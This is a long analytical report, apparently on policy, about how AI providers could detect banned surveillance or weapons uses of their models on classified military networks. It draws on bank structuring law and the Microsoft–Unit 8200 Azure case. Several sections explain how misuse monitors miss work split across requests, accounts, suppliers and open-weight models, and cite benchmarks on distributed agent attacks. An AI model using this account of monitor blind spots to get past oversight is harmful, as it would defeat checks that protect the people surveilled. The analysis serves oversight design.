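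A classifier tuned outside a classified network could make worse mistakes inside it. Military users write in abbreviations and code names that artificial prompts may not include. The classifier might flag a routine intelligence format because it resembles a dossier, or miss a real dossier because a code name replaces the word "activist". Engineers also need a sample of typical traffic to set the score that triggers an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues set some of their thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1 percent of the chatbot conversations in a collection called WildChat. A threshold that produces few alarms there could produce thousands among intelligence analysts. Anthropic could correct its nuclear classifier's mistakes because it could review the flagged conversations, but on Claude Gov it can't even see the risk scores.

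The nuclear project also had the advantage that the NNSA was helping to catch other people. To list warning signs of domestic surveillance, a provider would need the Department to describe in useful detail how its own staff might break the rules. Parts of the Department might be willing, particularly its lawyers and inspectors, but an office running a prohibited programme would have a strong incentive to leave out its own methods.

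Cleared staff could retrain the classifier inside the network, without removing anything secret, by labeling a sample of the flagged requests and rewriting the classifier's rules. Retraining can work quickly when engineers have access to the right material. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules of Fable 5's biology classifier to allow more harmless uses, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained it on new data. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in the company's tests. OpenAI's cleared engineers might be able to do something similar on a classified network.

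Retraining like this is a good way to handle unfamiliar language and formats. If a classifier keeps flagging a standard intelligence report, a few hundred labelled examples may be enough to stop it. But the 85 percent figure measures only how much less often the classifier fired. Anthropic checked that the new version would still generally fire on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish how many more violations that version might miss. Retraining also can't supply facts that aren't in the records.

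If the customer's staff label the examples used to retrain the classifier, they can mark their own violations as permitted, on purpose or by mistake, and the classifier will learn not to flag them. The provider's cleared staff could label the examples instead, but they would need to see the case files as well as the prompts. The retrained classifier might itself count as secret, since it could reveal something about the material it learned from, and then uncleared colleagues couldn't inspect it.

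Cleared staff could at least measure how well the monitor works. Some of Anthropic's testers once sent Claude nuclear prompts that were meant to look worrying, without knowing that the new classifier was running, and it caught the prompts. Staff on a classified network could run such tests systematically. For example, they could plant 100 invented prohibited projects among the real ones, without telling the reviewers, and count how many lead to an inquiry. If 60 did, the provider would have a rough detection rate of 60% for violations of that kind. The estimate would be too high for violations that the testers hadn't thought of, or for users who tried harder to hide.

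## When a prohibited use is spread over many requests, users and suppliers

A customer can avoid the $10,000 cash report by bringing in less cash at a time, and because the threshold is fixed and public, the customer knows how much less. In the 1980s, each of these smaller deposits was legal on its own. Drug traffickers laundered money through this kind of structuring during that decade, and several federal appeals courts did not regard it as a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*.

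### How the law answered structuring

In October 1986, Congress made the splitting itself a crime. The offence covers cash transactions of any size, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, if the purpose is to avoid the report. It applies even to lawfully earned money, according to the IRS's manual for its examiners, *4.26.13 Structuring* (2025). FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

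Defining a crime by the person's purpose proved difficult. In 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno and returned with $100,000 in cash to pay part of it. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went to several banks and bought a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) because prosecutors had not had to prove he knew that structuring transactions to avoid a report was illegal. The Court noted that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious", since a shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week only to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Congress changed the law within months, and prosecutors now need to prove only that the person meant to avoid the report.

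The law also requires banks to add up a customer's cash transactions, whatever the customer's purpose. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance from the council of US bank regulators, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one, even if they take place at different domestic branches, if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day.

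Suppose the Cleveland florist deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning, and her assistant deposits another $5,000 of the shop's takings into the same account at a different branch that afternoon. Neither deposit requires a report on its own. But the bank knows both belong to the shop, so it counts them as $11,000 for the day and must file a report.

The bank can add these deposits together because it knows whose money it is, received all of it on one day, and keeps its branches' records together. If the second deposit had arrived on Tuesday, or at another bank, nobody would have had a total above $10,000 to report. The bank would also normally have left out the $5,000 if the assistant had paid it into the account of a café that the florist owns through a separate company. Under FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), banks should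 presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent unless the facts show otherwise, for example because the businesses share staff and an address and pay each other's bills. GAO has recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify these rules.

When the total is too low to trigger a cash report, the bank must still file a suspicious activity report if it has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the cash report. Amounts close to $10,000 are not enough on their own, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). If a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday, FFIEC's *Appendix G* advises the bank to look into the account's history before drawing a conclusion. The automatic sum covers only one day's transactions at one bank, although the structuring offence can span several days and banks.

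### Why divided work is normal

A monitor that scores requests to a model one at a time can miss a prohibited project, because every request in it can be harmless on its own.

In a large organisation, this usually happens without anyone trying to evade a monitor. In the case of the purchased phone locations, one office might buy the data, a contractor prepare it, a software team maintain the program that searches it, and analysts read the results. Each might ask a model for help with their own part, and none would have much reason to explain the project's purpose. Some might not know it, since people doing classified work often learn only what their job requires.

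A contract clause modelled on the structuring offence would therefore miss most divided work, because it would apply only to people who split a task on purpose. The adding-up rule is a better model because it applies regardless of intent. But that rule adds up dollars, and requests to a model have no common unit, so a monitor can't add together a request to tidy a table and a request to find an address, then compare the total with a limit.

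One natural measure of mass surveillance is the number of different people on whom a project compiles information. A provider could set an alarm at, say, 1,000 people. Publishing that number would give customers the same incentive to stay below it that the $10,000 threshold created. If the provider kept it secret, the customer's lawyers couldn't tell staff where the limit was. Even an accurate count wouldn't show the people's nationalities or whether the project had legal authority. Counting is even less useful for the ban on autonomous weapons, because a single attack without a human decision could violate it.

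### Grouping requests and remembering them

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested how much a monitor gains from seeing more than one request. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, they built about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests in one conversation. Given one of these transcripts and a harmless one, both picked at random, monitors that read the conversation and judged the agent's actions would score the harmful one higher about 95 percent of the time.

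But all 17 monitor set-ups were poor at recognising when the conversation became harmful, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. That matters less for a ban on a year-long surveillance programme, where an alarm in the third month is still useful, than for a ban on a missile launch, where an alarm afterwards is too late. The study also allowed its monitors to flag up to a tenth of harmless transcripts, which would mean up to 100,000 false alarms in a million harmless sessions.

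Monitoring agents that operate a computer directly is harder than monitoring plain text. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that four monitors all detected malicious computer tasks less often than ordinary malicious prompts, probably because a single low-level action gives so little context. The monitors generally did better when they could also read the agent's written reasoning.

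A single conversation still shows only part of the work if the work is spread over many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studied hacking exercises divided in this way. An ordinary monitor, which judged each account's transcript separately, could take more than twice as long to detect them as it took to detect other attacks. The researchers then built a monitor that scores each request, groups it with similar requests from other accounts, and has a language model read the most suspicious ones together once enough have accumulated. This adds negligible delay for about 99 percent of traffic.

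The new monitor did better, but its advantage depended on how much harmless traffic surrounded the attacks:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Attacks caught by the ordinary monitor | Attacks caught by the monitor with memory | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 81–87% | 2–3% |
| 100 | 55% | 66% | about 1.5% |

Conditions on a classified network could be far less favourable than in either row. The earlier example, with 20 prohibited sessions in a million, has about 50,000 harmless sessions for each prohibited one. At the error rate in the bottom row, the monitor would raise nearly 15,000 false alarms in that example.

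A more basic problem with grouping requests by similarity is that the parts of an agency's surveillance project may have less in common with one another than with permitted work elsewhere. The hacking exercises left related traces because their parts shared a target. The contractor's data preparation, however, looks like any other contractor's, so a monitor that groups similar requests would group it with permitted work.

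Grouping by project avoids this, and it can also make a much larger share of alarms real, as in the calculation for 2,000 projects. But the provider needs to know which requests belong to which project. If the customer supplies the labels, a label as broad as "intelligence analysis" could cover half the network. If a shared program sends requests for hundreds of users through one account, the account name won't show which project a request belongs to. A provider with full logs could look for connections between requests, such as the same staff, the same files, or one program's output appearing in another's input, much as a bank does with the florist's two companies. Grouping by customer needs no labels, but it puts everything the Department does into one group, which is bound to contain both permitted and prohibited work.

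Keeping records for longer helps when a project keeps producing evidence. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate stopped rising after the first few thousand words. A provider with limited storage might therefore learn more by keeping a short excerpt from every session than by keeping a few sessions in full.

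A monitor that remembers past requests can also add up innocent ones until they trigger an alarm. An early version of the same monitor kept ambiguous examples for too long and produced too many false alarms. If a lawful targeting office makes one suspicious-looking request a week, an alarm set to go off after ten such requests would go off in ten weeks, and a reviewer would then have to clear the office or reset the count. Raising the threshold to 50 would delay the alarm to 50 weeks, but a prohibited project that made suspicious-looking requests at the same rate could also run for almost a year before triggering it. On a classified network, a long memory also requires keeping a growing archive of secret prompts, which would be a valuable target for spies.

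### What banks may tell each other

If the florist's second deposit goes to another bank, the two banks may share what they know under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. The section protects financial institutions from liability when they register with FinCEN and share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Taking part is voluntary, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*.

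The programme broadened in June 2026, when the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced guidance confirming that banks may also share information about suspected fraud, including internet addresses and signs that several accounts have the same owner. A bank may do so even if it has no reason to believe that the other bank has ever dealt with the suspect, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)*. This matters when a scheme is spread across several banks, because a bank that sees one part often can't know which banks see the others.

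Legal permission has not made sharing routine. FinCEN (2024) counted 7,790 registered institutions in fiscal 2023. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Releases Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) compares that with about 294,000 businesses registered to file reports with FinCEN, though many of these are not banks. FinCEN also found that about 1,300 institutions mentioned the programme in their suspicious activity reports that year, in some 26,400 reports, well under 1 percent of the total. These mentions don't include conversations that cleared a customer or never made it into a report, so they somewhat understate the programme's use. Many banks have been wary of discussing suspected fraud with one another, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, and the new protection rests on guidance that a later administration could rewrite.

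To recognize a project split among several suppliers, AI companies would need to share more than the occasional tips they already pass each other, and they would need to know that they were discussing the same project. This is easier on a government network than in banking because the customer issues the logins, so one analyst could have the same identity with every supplier, whereas a launderer can open accounts in several names.

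### Several companies' models on one network

On its classified networks, the Department of War could combine its eight suppliers' models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Each remedy works less well when a project uses several models.

Grouping sessions by project is less effective when a project uses several providers, because each provider sees only some of the sessions. In the earlier example, a provider that counted flags caught about 99 percent of projects in which ten of 500 sessions were prohibited. If the sessions are spread evenly over four providers with equally good monitors, each sees two or three of the prohibited ones. Each provider can set its alarm at four flags instead of eight and still raise a false alarm on only about 0.4 percent of innocent projects. But the chance that any of the four raises an alarm on the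 prohibited project falls to about two in three. If one of the four models is open-weight and nobody monitors it, the chance falls to a little over half.

These figures are probably optimistic, because they assume that false flags fall at random and that every monitor is as good as the one in the original example. They do show how much sharing would help, since four suppliers that pooled all their flags would be back at 99 percent.

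A provider can also track a project only while its contract lasts. Even if Anthropic had been able to keep a complete history of each classified project, that history would have ended when the Department moved the work to other companies, and the new suppliers would have started with none. The same happens on a smaller scale whenever an office switches to a newer or cheaper model from another company.

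Sharing information among suppliers can't fill the gaps left by open-weight models, because the company that released the model receives no requests and has nothing to share. It also doesn't help with the customer's own software. Once a model has helped to write a program that matches phones with names, the program can run every night without sending a request to any model. The suppliers might together hold a complete record of how the program was written and still not know whom it tracked. Banks similarly can't see cash that never enters an account, but people who want to spend a large sum will often need a bank eventually, while a customer with a finished surveillance program may never need an AI company again to run it.

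All these records could be combined only on the customer's own network. The Department could send every request through a single gateway, including requests to the models it runs itself, and log the activity of its other programs alongside them. An auditor with that log could piece together a project's activity, as a bank combines the records of one customer's deposits at two branches. But the log would belong to the Department, and a provider would see only what the Department chose to share.

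## How Microsoft investigated a military customer without reading its data

In 2025, journalists reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, for mass surveillance of Palestinians, which Microsoft's terms forbid. Microsoft investigated twice and says it never read the customer's data. It found nothing the first time, but the second time it found enough to cut off some services. The case is the clearest public example of what a supplier can learn about a customer from its own records.

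### The review that found nothing

In January 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* used leaked commercial records to show that the Israeli military's monthly use of Azure's AI services rose sevenfold in October 2023, when the Gaza war began, and by March 2024 was 64 times the pre-war level. Translation made up about half of the average monthly use in the first year of the war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model about a quarter.

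A month later, an Associated Press (AP) investigation, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), put the increase by March 2024 at nearly 200 times. The two investigations probably used different baselines or measures. AP also found that the military's data stored with Microsoft had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13,600 terabytes.

These records showed the amount of the military's use, but not its purpose. An Israeli intelligence officer told AP that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate calls and messages it had gathered through mass surveillance.

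In its May 15 response, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and a review by an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms. It said these included interviews with dozens of employees and an assessment of documents. The reviews did not cover software on the ministry's own servers or its work on other companies' clouds, because Microsoft could see neither. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that Microsoft did not name the outside firm, release the firm's report, or say whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military.

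Interviews can reveal what a customer is doing, which a storage bill can't, but only if the employees know and will say. The Guardian's *Microsoft investigates Israeli military’s use of Azure cloud storage* (2025) reported that the review had relied partly on assurances from staff in Israel. Some executives at headquarters later found they couldn't verify what those staff had said, and wondered whether some felt more loyal to the military than to Microsoft. These doubts come from unnamed sources, and Microsoft has never said publicly that its staff misled it. But it was relying on some of the people with the closest ties to the customer, as several of the employees who managed projects with the intelligence unit had said online that they had served in it or were reservists.

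### What the journalists learned from insiders

*‘A million calls an hour’*, an investigation published on August 6 by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, had been storing recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians each day in a separate area of Azure since 2022. Officers previously had to choose their targets before recording them, but the archive let them listen to past calls of anyone who later became of interest. Recordings were usually kept for about a month. Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped prepare airstrikes.

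The journalists had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the documents suggested that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the data may have belonged to other units.

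Someone at Microsoft who saw only the archive's size couldn't have told whether it held phone calls or drone footage. Its 11,500 terabytes would also hold about eight months of continuous video from a thousand cameras, at two gigabytes an hour each.

Some of Microsoft's engineers apparently knew more about the data than the accountants did. The leaked documents suggest they understood that it would include raw intelligence and audio files. They worked with the unit daily on security and were told not to mention it by name. An intelligence source said Microsoft's staff in Israel weren't supposed to know exactly what the project was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had "no information" about the kind of data the unit stored and had not been aware of any surveillance of civilians.

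If the documents are accurate, the first of the four conditions for detection was met for years, because people working for Microsoft had received a signal. It went no further, perhaps because nobody who could act on it heard about it or wanted to act. The documents also show that Microsoft expected hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue from the unit, which gave the company's staff little reason to ask awkward questions.

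After the story appeared, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working" with it on storing or processing data. Several Microsoft sources told The Guardian that this surprised the company's leaders, since Microsoft openly sold cloud storage to the military. Billing records are weak evidence of what a customer uses a service for, but they can disprove a customer's claim that it doesn't use the service.

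### What the business records could establish

Microsoft opened a second review on August 15 and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it, with help from technical consultants. The investigators examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's files. On September 25, fifty days after The Guardian's story, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that they had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including evidence of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled specified storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry.

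Microsoft already had its own billing records in May, and the press had published some of the totals. But its earlier statement had mainly addressed whether its technology had harmed people in Gaza, which billing records can hardly show. The August story gave investigators a specific claim to check, because it named a unit, a type of data and a country. If the story was true, Microsoft's records should show a very large amount of storage in the Netherlands, and they evidently did.

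That evidence didn't prove the recordings were of civilians. Emails and messages might have proved it, since staff would have had to discuss the data to store it. But Microsoft hasn't published any, so outsiders can't tell how much the decision depended on storage bills and how much on what employees wrote.

Microsoft's public finding was narrower than some reports of it. An AP story, republished by SecurityWeek as *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, said the review had found that the company's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Microsoft confirmed only parts of the reporting and did not name the unit. It had enough evidence to enforce its terms, though perhaps not to prove a violation.

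Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026. Microsoft could seek this explanation without opening any files because it was up to the ministry, which knew what the data was, to provide it. Microsoft hasn't said how the ministry responded.

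Smith thanked The Guardian because some of its sources had "information we could not access" under Microsoft's privacy commitments. The business records corroborated a violation that insiders had already described to journalists. There is no sign that Microsoft would have used the records to find the violation without the reporting, and the archive had existed for about three years by then.

Amazon's earlier action against NSO, an Israeli spyware company, also followed outside revelations. In Globes' *Microsoft president*, the legal scholar Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler recalled that Amazon barred NSO from its cloud after it emerged how NSO had used the service. But these examples include only cases that became public. A supplier that caught a government customer by itself might end the service quietly, and a violation that no insider reported might never become known.

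### What happened to the data

The archive had apparently left Microsoft's servers before the company cut the unit off. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* repeated The Guardian's finding that up to 8,000 terabytes had been hastily moved from a Dutch data centre after the August story. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the IDF commented.

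*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that, according to Israeli military officials, Unit 8200 had expected the cut-off and backed up its data. A security official told AP that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the IDF. The official had an obvious motive to say so, but with fifty days' warning, the unit could well have saved everything it needed.

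Microsoft wouldn't tell AP how it would stop the military from moving the work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Without reading the content, Microsoft could watch for another large rise in storage, but it could miss an archive that the unit had split among many subscriptions.

The move may also have put evidence out of reach of regulators, who can demand records that a supplier has promised not to open, but only while those records exist. In December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission about Microsoft's handling of the data. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reported that the complaint cited allegations by Microsoft employees that the company had helped to remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft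 Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) reported that the council also gave the regulator internal Microsoft files, and that Microsoft disputed the council's claims about the effectiveness of the company's inquiries. The Commission said it was assessing the complaint, according to Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025).

Microsoft will probably also be able to see less in future because it enforced its terms. The ministry's computing units have moved much of their work to Amazon and Google, and the ministry wants a smaller contract when it renews at the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), which cites the Israeli newspaper Globes. Berger warns that security agencies may avoid private suppliers altogether if such cut-offs become common.

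### Microsoft's five follow-up steps

The June 2026 summary said that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. It also announced five follow-up steps, based partly on the firm's suggestions:

1. Improve the human rights checks that Microsoft makes before it signs contracts for national security work.
2. Review how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
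3. Periodically review its acceptable-use and national security policies, and how they apply when a project grows or a conflict begins.
4. Give employees clearer guidance on what the policies prohibit and when to raise a question with more senior staff.
5. Give employees more ways to report concerns, including anonymously through a new "Trusted Technology Review" section of its internal reporting site.

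Most of these steps are meant to get information already held by employees or customers to someone who can act on it. None of them involves reading customers' data or monitoring it automatically.

The first could also help with later investigations. If a customer has to describe its plans before it signs, Microsoft can compare those plans with the customer's bills, as the Cleveland bank compared the florist's deposits with what she had told it to expect. Microsoft already had some practice in asking. When it gave Israel emergency help to rescue hostages in the weeks after October 7, 2023, it approved some requests and denied others, so it must have had some idea of what each was for.

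The second step addresses a conflict for Microsoft employees with security clearances, who may know that a customer is breaking the terms but may not be free to tell headquarters. According to the leaked records, such employees had to approve and oversee the cloud services in one highly classified unit of the Israeli prime minister's office.

In May 2026, the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after an internal investigation, and several managers in its governance division reportedly left too. Microsoft's summary does not mention these departures. According to The Decoder, again citing Globes, the internal investigation examined whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. This suggests that headquarters took its doubts about the Israeli staff seriously, whatever the investigation concluded.

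The reporting channel will work only if employees believe it is safe. Microsoft promises not to retaliate against people who use it. But according to AP, more than a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests over the company's role in Gaza. Other employees may not distinguish sharply between protesting and reporting.

Microsoft insiders are still giving information to people outside the company. In December 2026, two advocacy groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. The groups relied on a Microsoft whistleblower's records, which Amnesty International's Security Lab had reviewed. The groups say that technical logs show Dutch servers handling the app's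 monitoring and security functions. If so, Microsoft could learn more about the use from these logs than from a storage bill.

### What an AI provider could learn from similar records

A model provider could use much of the same evidence if it or its cloud host can see the records. The table shows what each kind of record revealed in the Microsoft case and what evidence would remain if the customer ran the model behind an air gap.

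| Record | What it showed in the Microsoft case | What a model provider might learn | What remains behind an air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage volumes | A huge rise in AI use, and thousands of terabytes in one country | That a large new project has begun | What the customer bought, but not how much it used |
| Services and languages | Heavy use of translation and speech-to-text | Whether the work involves, for example, Arabic or English | Only what the customer reports |
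| Support requests | 19,000 hours of engineering help in nine months | What the customer is trying to build | Questions that the customer chooses to send out |
| Staff on site | Some engineers apparently knew about the audio files | The purpose, if documents or conversations reveal it | The same, if the customer lets staff in |

Usage volumes are easiest to interpret when the customer's normal work is stable. The Israeli military's use soared when a war began, but the war would have increased its lawful work too. A new classified deployment would also have no past usage to compare against.

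Microsoft could see translation use separately because Azure sells translation as its own service. A general-purpose language model can translate, summarise and write code under a single price, so the bill shows only how much text went in and came out. The ratio of output to input can hint at the task, since a translation is about as long as the original, while a program that rates each message for danger returns only a number. But the ratio would be the same whether the messages came from foreign soldiers or American activists.

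Counting requests by language could narrow that down a little. The provider's software could keep the counts and delete the text, which a customer might accept more readily than keeping the prompts. A sudden rise in English phone transcripts at an office that normally works on Russian ones would justify asking the customer about it, even though English speakers aren't necessarily American.

The Israeli military bought GPT-4 through Azure, so Microsoft, not OpenAI, billed it. When reporters asked OpenAI what it knew about the military's use of its products, a spokesperson said only that the company "does not have a partnership with the IDF".

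Engineers who help the customer may learn much more than the bills show. Israel's Defense Ministry bought 19,000 hours of support between October 2023 and June 2024, enough to occupy about 13 engineers full time. To fix a system that keeps failing, an engineer often has to know what kind of files it processes, how many there are and where the results go. OpenAI's cleared engineers in the Department of War could learn as much. They could also become as close to the customer as Microsoft's developers were. One Israeli intelligence officer described those developers as "people who are already working with the unit".

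An air gap prevents the continuous measurement of use that confirmed The Guardian's story. About a third of the purchases in the leaked Israeli records were for air-gapped systems, and the records don't show what the military did with them. Microsoft could measure the storage in the Netherlands because the data was in its own buildings. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have cost Unit 8200 significantly less than moving its data to Microsoft's servers. If the unit had bought servers, its officers could still have described the archive to journalists, but Microsoft would have had no storage records to check their account against.

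## Who may look, and whom a provider may tell

Microsoft could search its own bills and emails without asking its customer. A model provider that wants to read prompts on a classified network needs the customer's permission, because the customer controls the machines and decides which information on them is secret. The customer has some good reasons to refuse.

### The case for keeping the provider out

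A provider that reads military requests may learn of operations in advance. Before a raid, officers might ask a model to summarise intercepted calls about a building's guards, compare landing sites and translate a warning for the neighbours. Anyone who read all three requests could guess where the raid would happen, and perhaps when.

The provider's reviewers would also be attractive targets for foreign spies. The government normally limits the damage a spy can do by showing each person only the secrets their work requires. A reviewer who checked alarms from the whole network would see parts of many projects, so recruiting that one person could expose more secrets than recruiting several analysts.

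The amount of secret material a reviewer sees depends heavily on the monitor's false alarm rate. In the earlier example of a million sessions, reviewers would open about 5,000 permitted sessions to find 18 prohibited ones. If the monitor judged whole projects instead, reviewers would open only about ten permitted projects but read much more of each.

The Department of War has mostly argued instead that a supplier's influence over a model endangers operations. Under Secretary Michael wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He also cited the Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which he wrote "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude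 Supply Label*, 2026). Press reports in the court record linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

Anthropic responds that it has no influence over a model once the Department is using it, and that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The first point is well supported, but it doesn't cover future models, which Anthropic shapes through training. The appeals court in Washington observed that the Department can't rely on models "trapped in amber".

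A reviewer, however, only needs to read the logs. If the network sends out copies of its logs and accepts nothing back, the provider can't use that connection to stop or change the model. The provider could still use what it learns as leverage, for example by threatening to cancel the contract just before an operation. But that threat is much weaker than being able to switch the model off, since the deployed model would keep running. The risk of leaks and spying is a better reason to refuse read-only access than the risk of interference.

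### The case for letting someone look

If nobody outside the Department can check whether it is complying with a ban, the public has only the Department's word. The people under surveillance can't easily check, because they don't know they are being watched. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign intelligence programme because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their calls.

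Both sides can cite Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor and revealed in 2013 that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A secret court had approved the programme, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. Snowden also exposed many operations against foreign targets, the kind of disclosure a government fears from an outsider with access.

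Congress, the courts or inspectors general, who are the watchdogs inside government departments, could serve as the outsider instead of the provider. They have public authority and don't sell the product. A company chooses its own red lines and can change them when a large contract is at stake. The appeals court's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

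A customer agrees to a usage policy by contract, and the policy can forbid lawful uses, such as analysing location data that an agency has bought. Public watchdogs mainly look for broken laws. No inspector general has an obvious duty to look for lawful uses that breach the policy, so if the provider can't look for them either, probably nobody will.

### How US law opened bank records

US law settled a similar argument about bank records mostly in favour of government access. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping rules in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). In *United States v. Miller* (1976), agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery subpoenaed Miller's records from two banks, which complied without telling him. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect the records, because they belonged to the banks and Miller had chosen to reveal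 his affairs to them.

Congress restored some privacy in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. To see a customer's records, a federal agency generally needs the customer's consent, a warrant, a subpoena or a formal written request. The agency must describe the records it wants and usually has to notify the customer, who then has at least ten days to object in court. The Act protects individuals and small partnerships but not companies, so the Cleveland florist would lose its protection if she incorporated her shop. The Act exempts reports that the Bank Secrecy Act requires, so her bank can still file a suspicious activity report without telling her.

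These laws let the state examine a citizen's affairs through a company, but here the company wants to examine the affairs of the state, which is its customer. A provider cannot subpoena the Department when a classifier raises an alarm, so it depends on the access its contract grants.

The reasoning in *Miller* also applies poorly when the Department is the customer. A person who reveals his affairs to a bank takes the risk that the bank will tell the government, but secrecy law still covers what the Department reveals to a provider. The law shields a bank from lawsuits when it reports a customer, while an engineer who reports the Department to the wrong person could go to prison.

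The 1978 Act could still be a useful model for a contract. Before opening a flagged project, the provider would have to notify the Department in writing of its reasons and the records it wanted. The Department would have ten days to take any objection to an arbitrator with a security clearance. This would prevent reviewers from browsing through secrets, but it would also give a dishonest office ten days to remove evidence from its files. The Act lets a court delay notice to the customer when there is a risk of that kind. A contract could instead have the provider notify the Department's lawyers but not the office under suspicion.

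### Clearances and the need to know

A security clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information, but Executive Order 13526 (2009) also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know". A person has a need-to-know if the executive branch determines that they require the information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function".

Enforcing a company's usage policy is not obviously a governmental function, though it could become part of one if the Department wrote enforcement into the contract. Without such a term, an OpenAI engineer who is allowed to repair a classifier might break the rules if she used the same login to search for surveillance of Americans, even if she found some.

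The Department can also revoke the clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal workers' appeals couldn't review the merits of such a decision.

### Whom an employee could tell

Suppose the engineer does have permission to open an alert and finds that an analyst has reconstructed the movements of everyone in an American city. The table shows whom she could tell.

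| Recipient | Could she give secret details? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's managers, lawyers or security staff | Yes, if they are cleared and need to know | They may have approved the project |
| The Department's inspector general | Yes, through a secure channel | The project may break the contract but no law |
| The intelligence committees of Congress | Yes, if she is eligible and follows the legal procedure | The procedure mainly covers intelligence agencies |
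| A cleared manager at her company | Only if the manager needs to know | The contract may not give managers that need |
| An uncleared manager | No | The manager may be the one who can end the contract |
| The press or the public | No | She could go to prison |

Telling the customer is the simplest option, and it may be enough if the analyst acted alone. If senior officials ordered the project, the inspector general is a better choice. But the law lets the Secretary block the inspector general's investigations of sensitive operational plans and intelligence matters to protect national security, as long as Congress receives an explanation.

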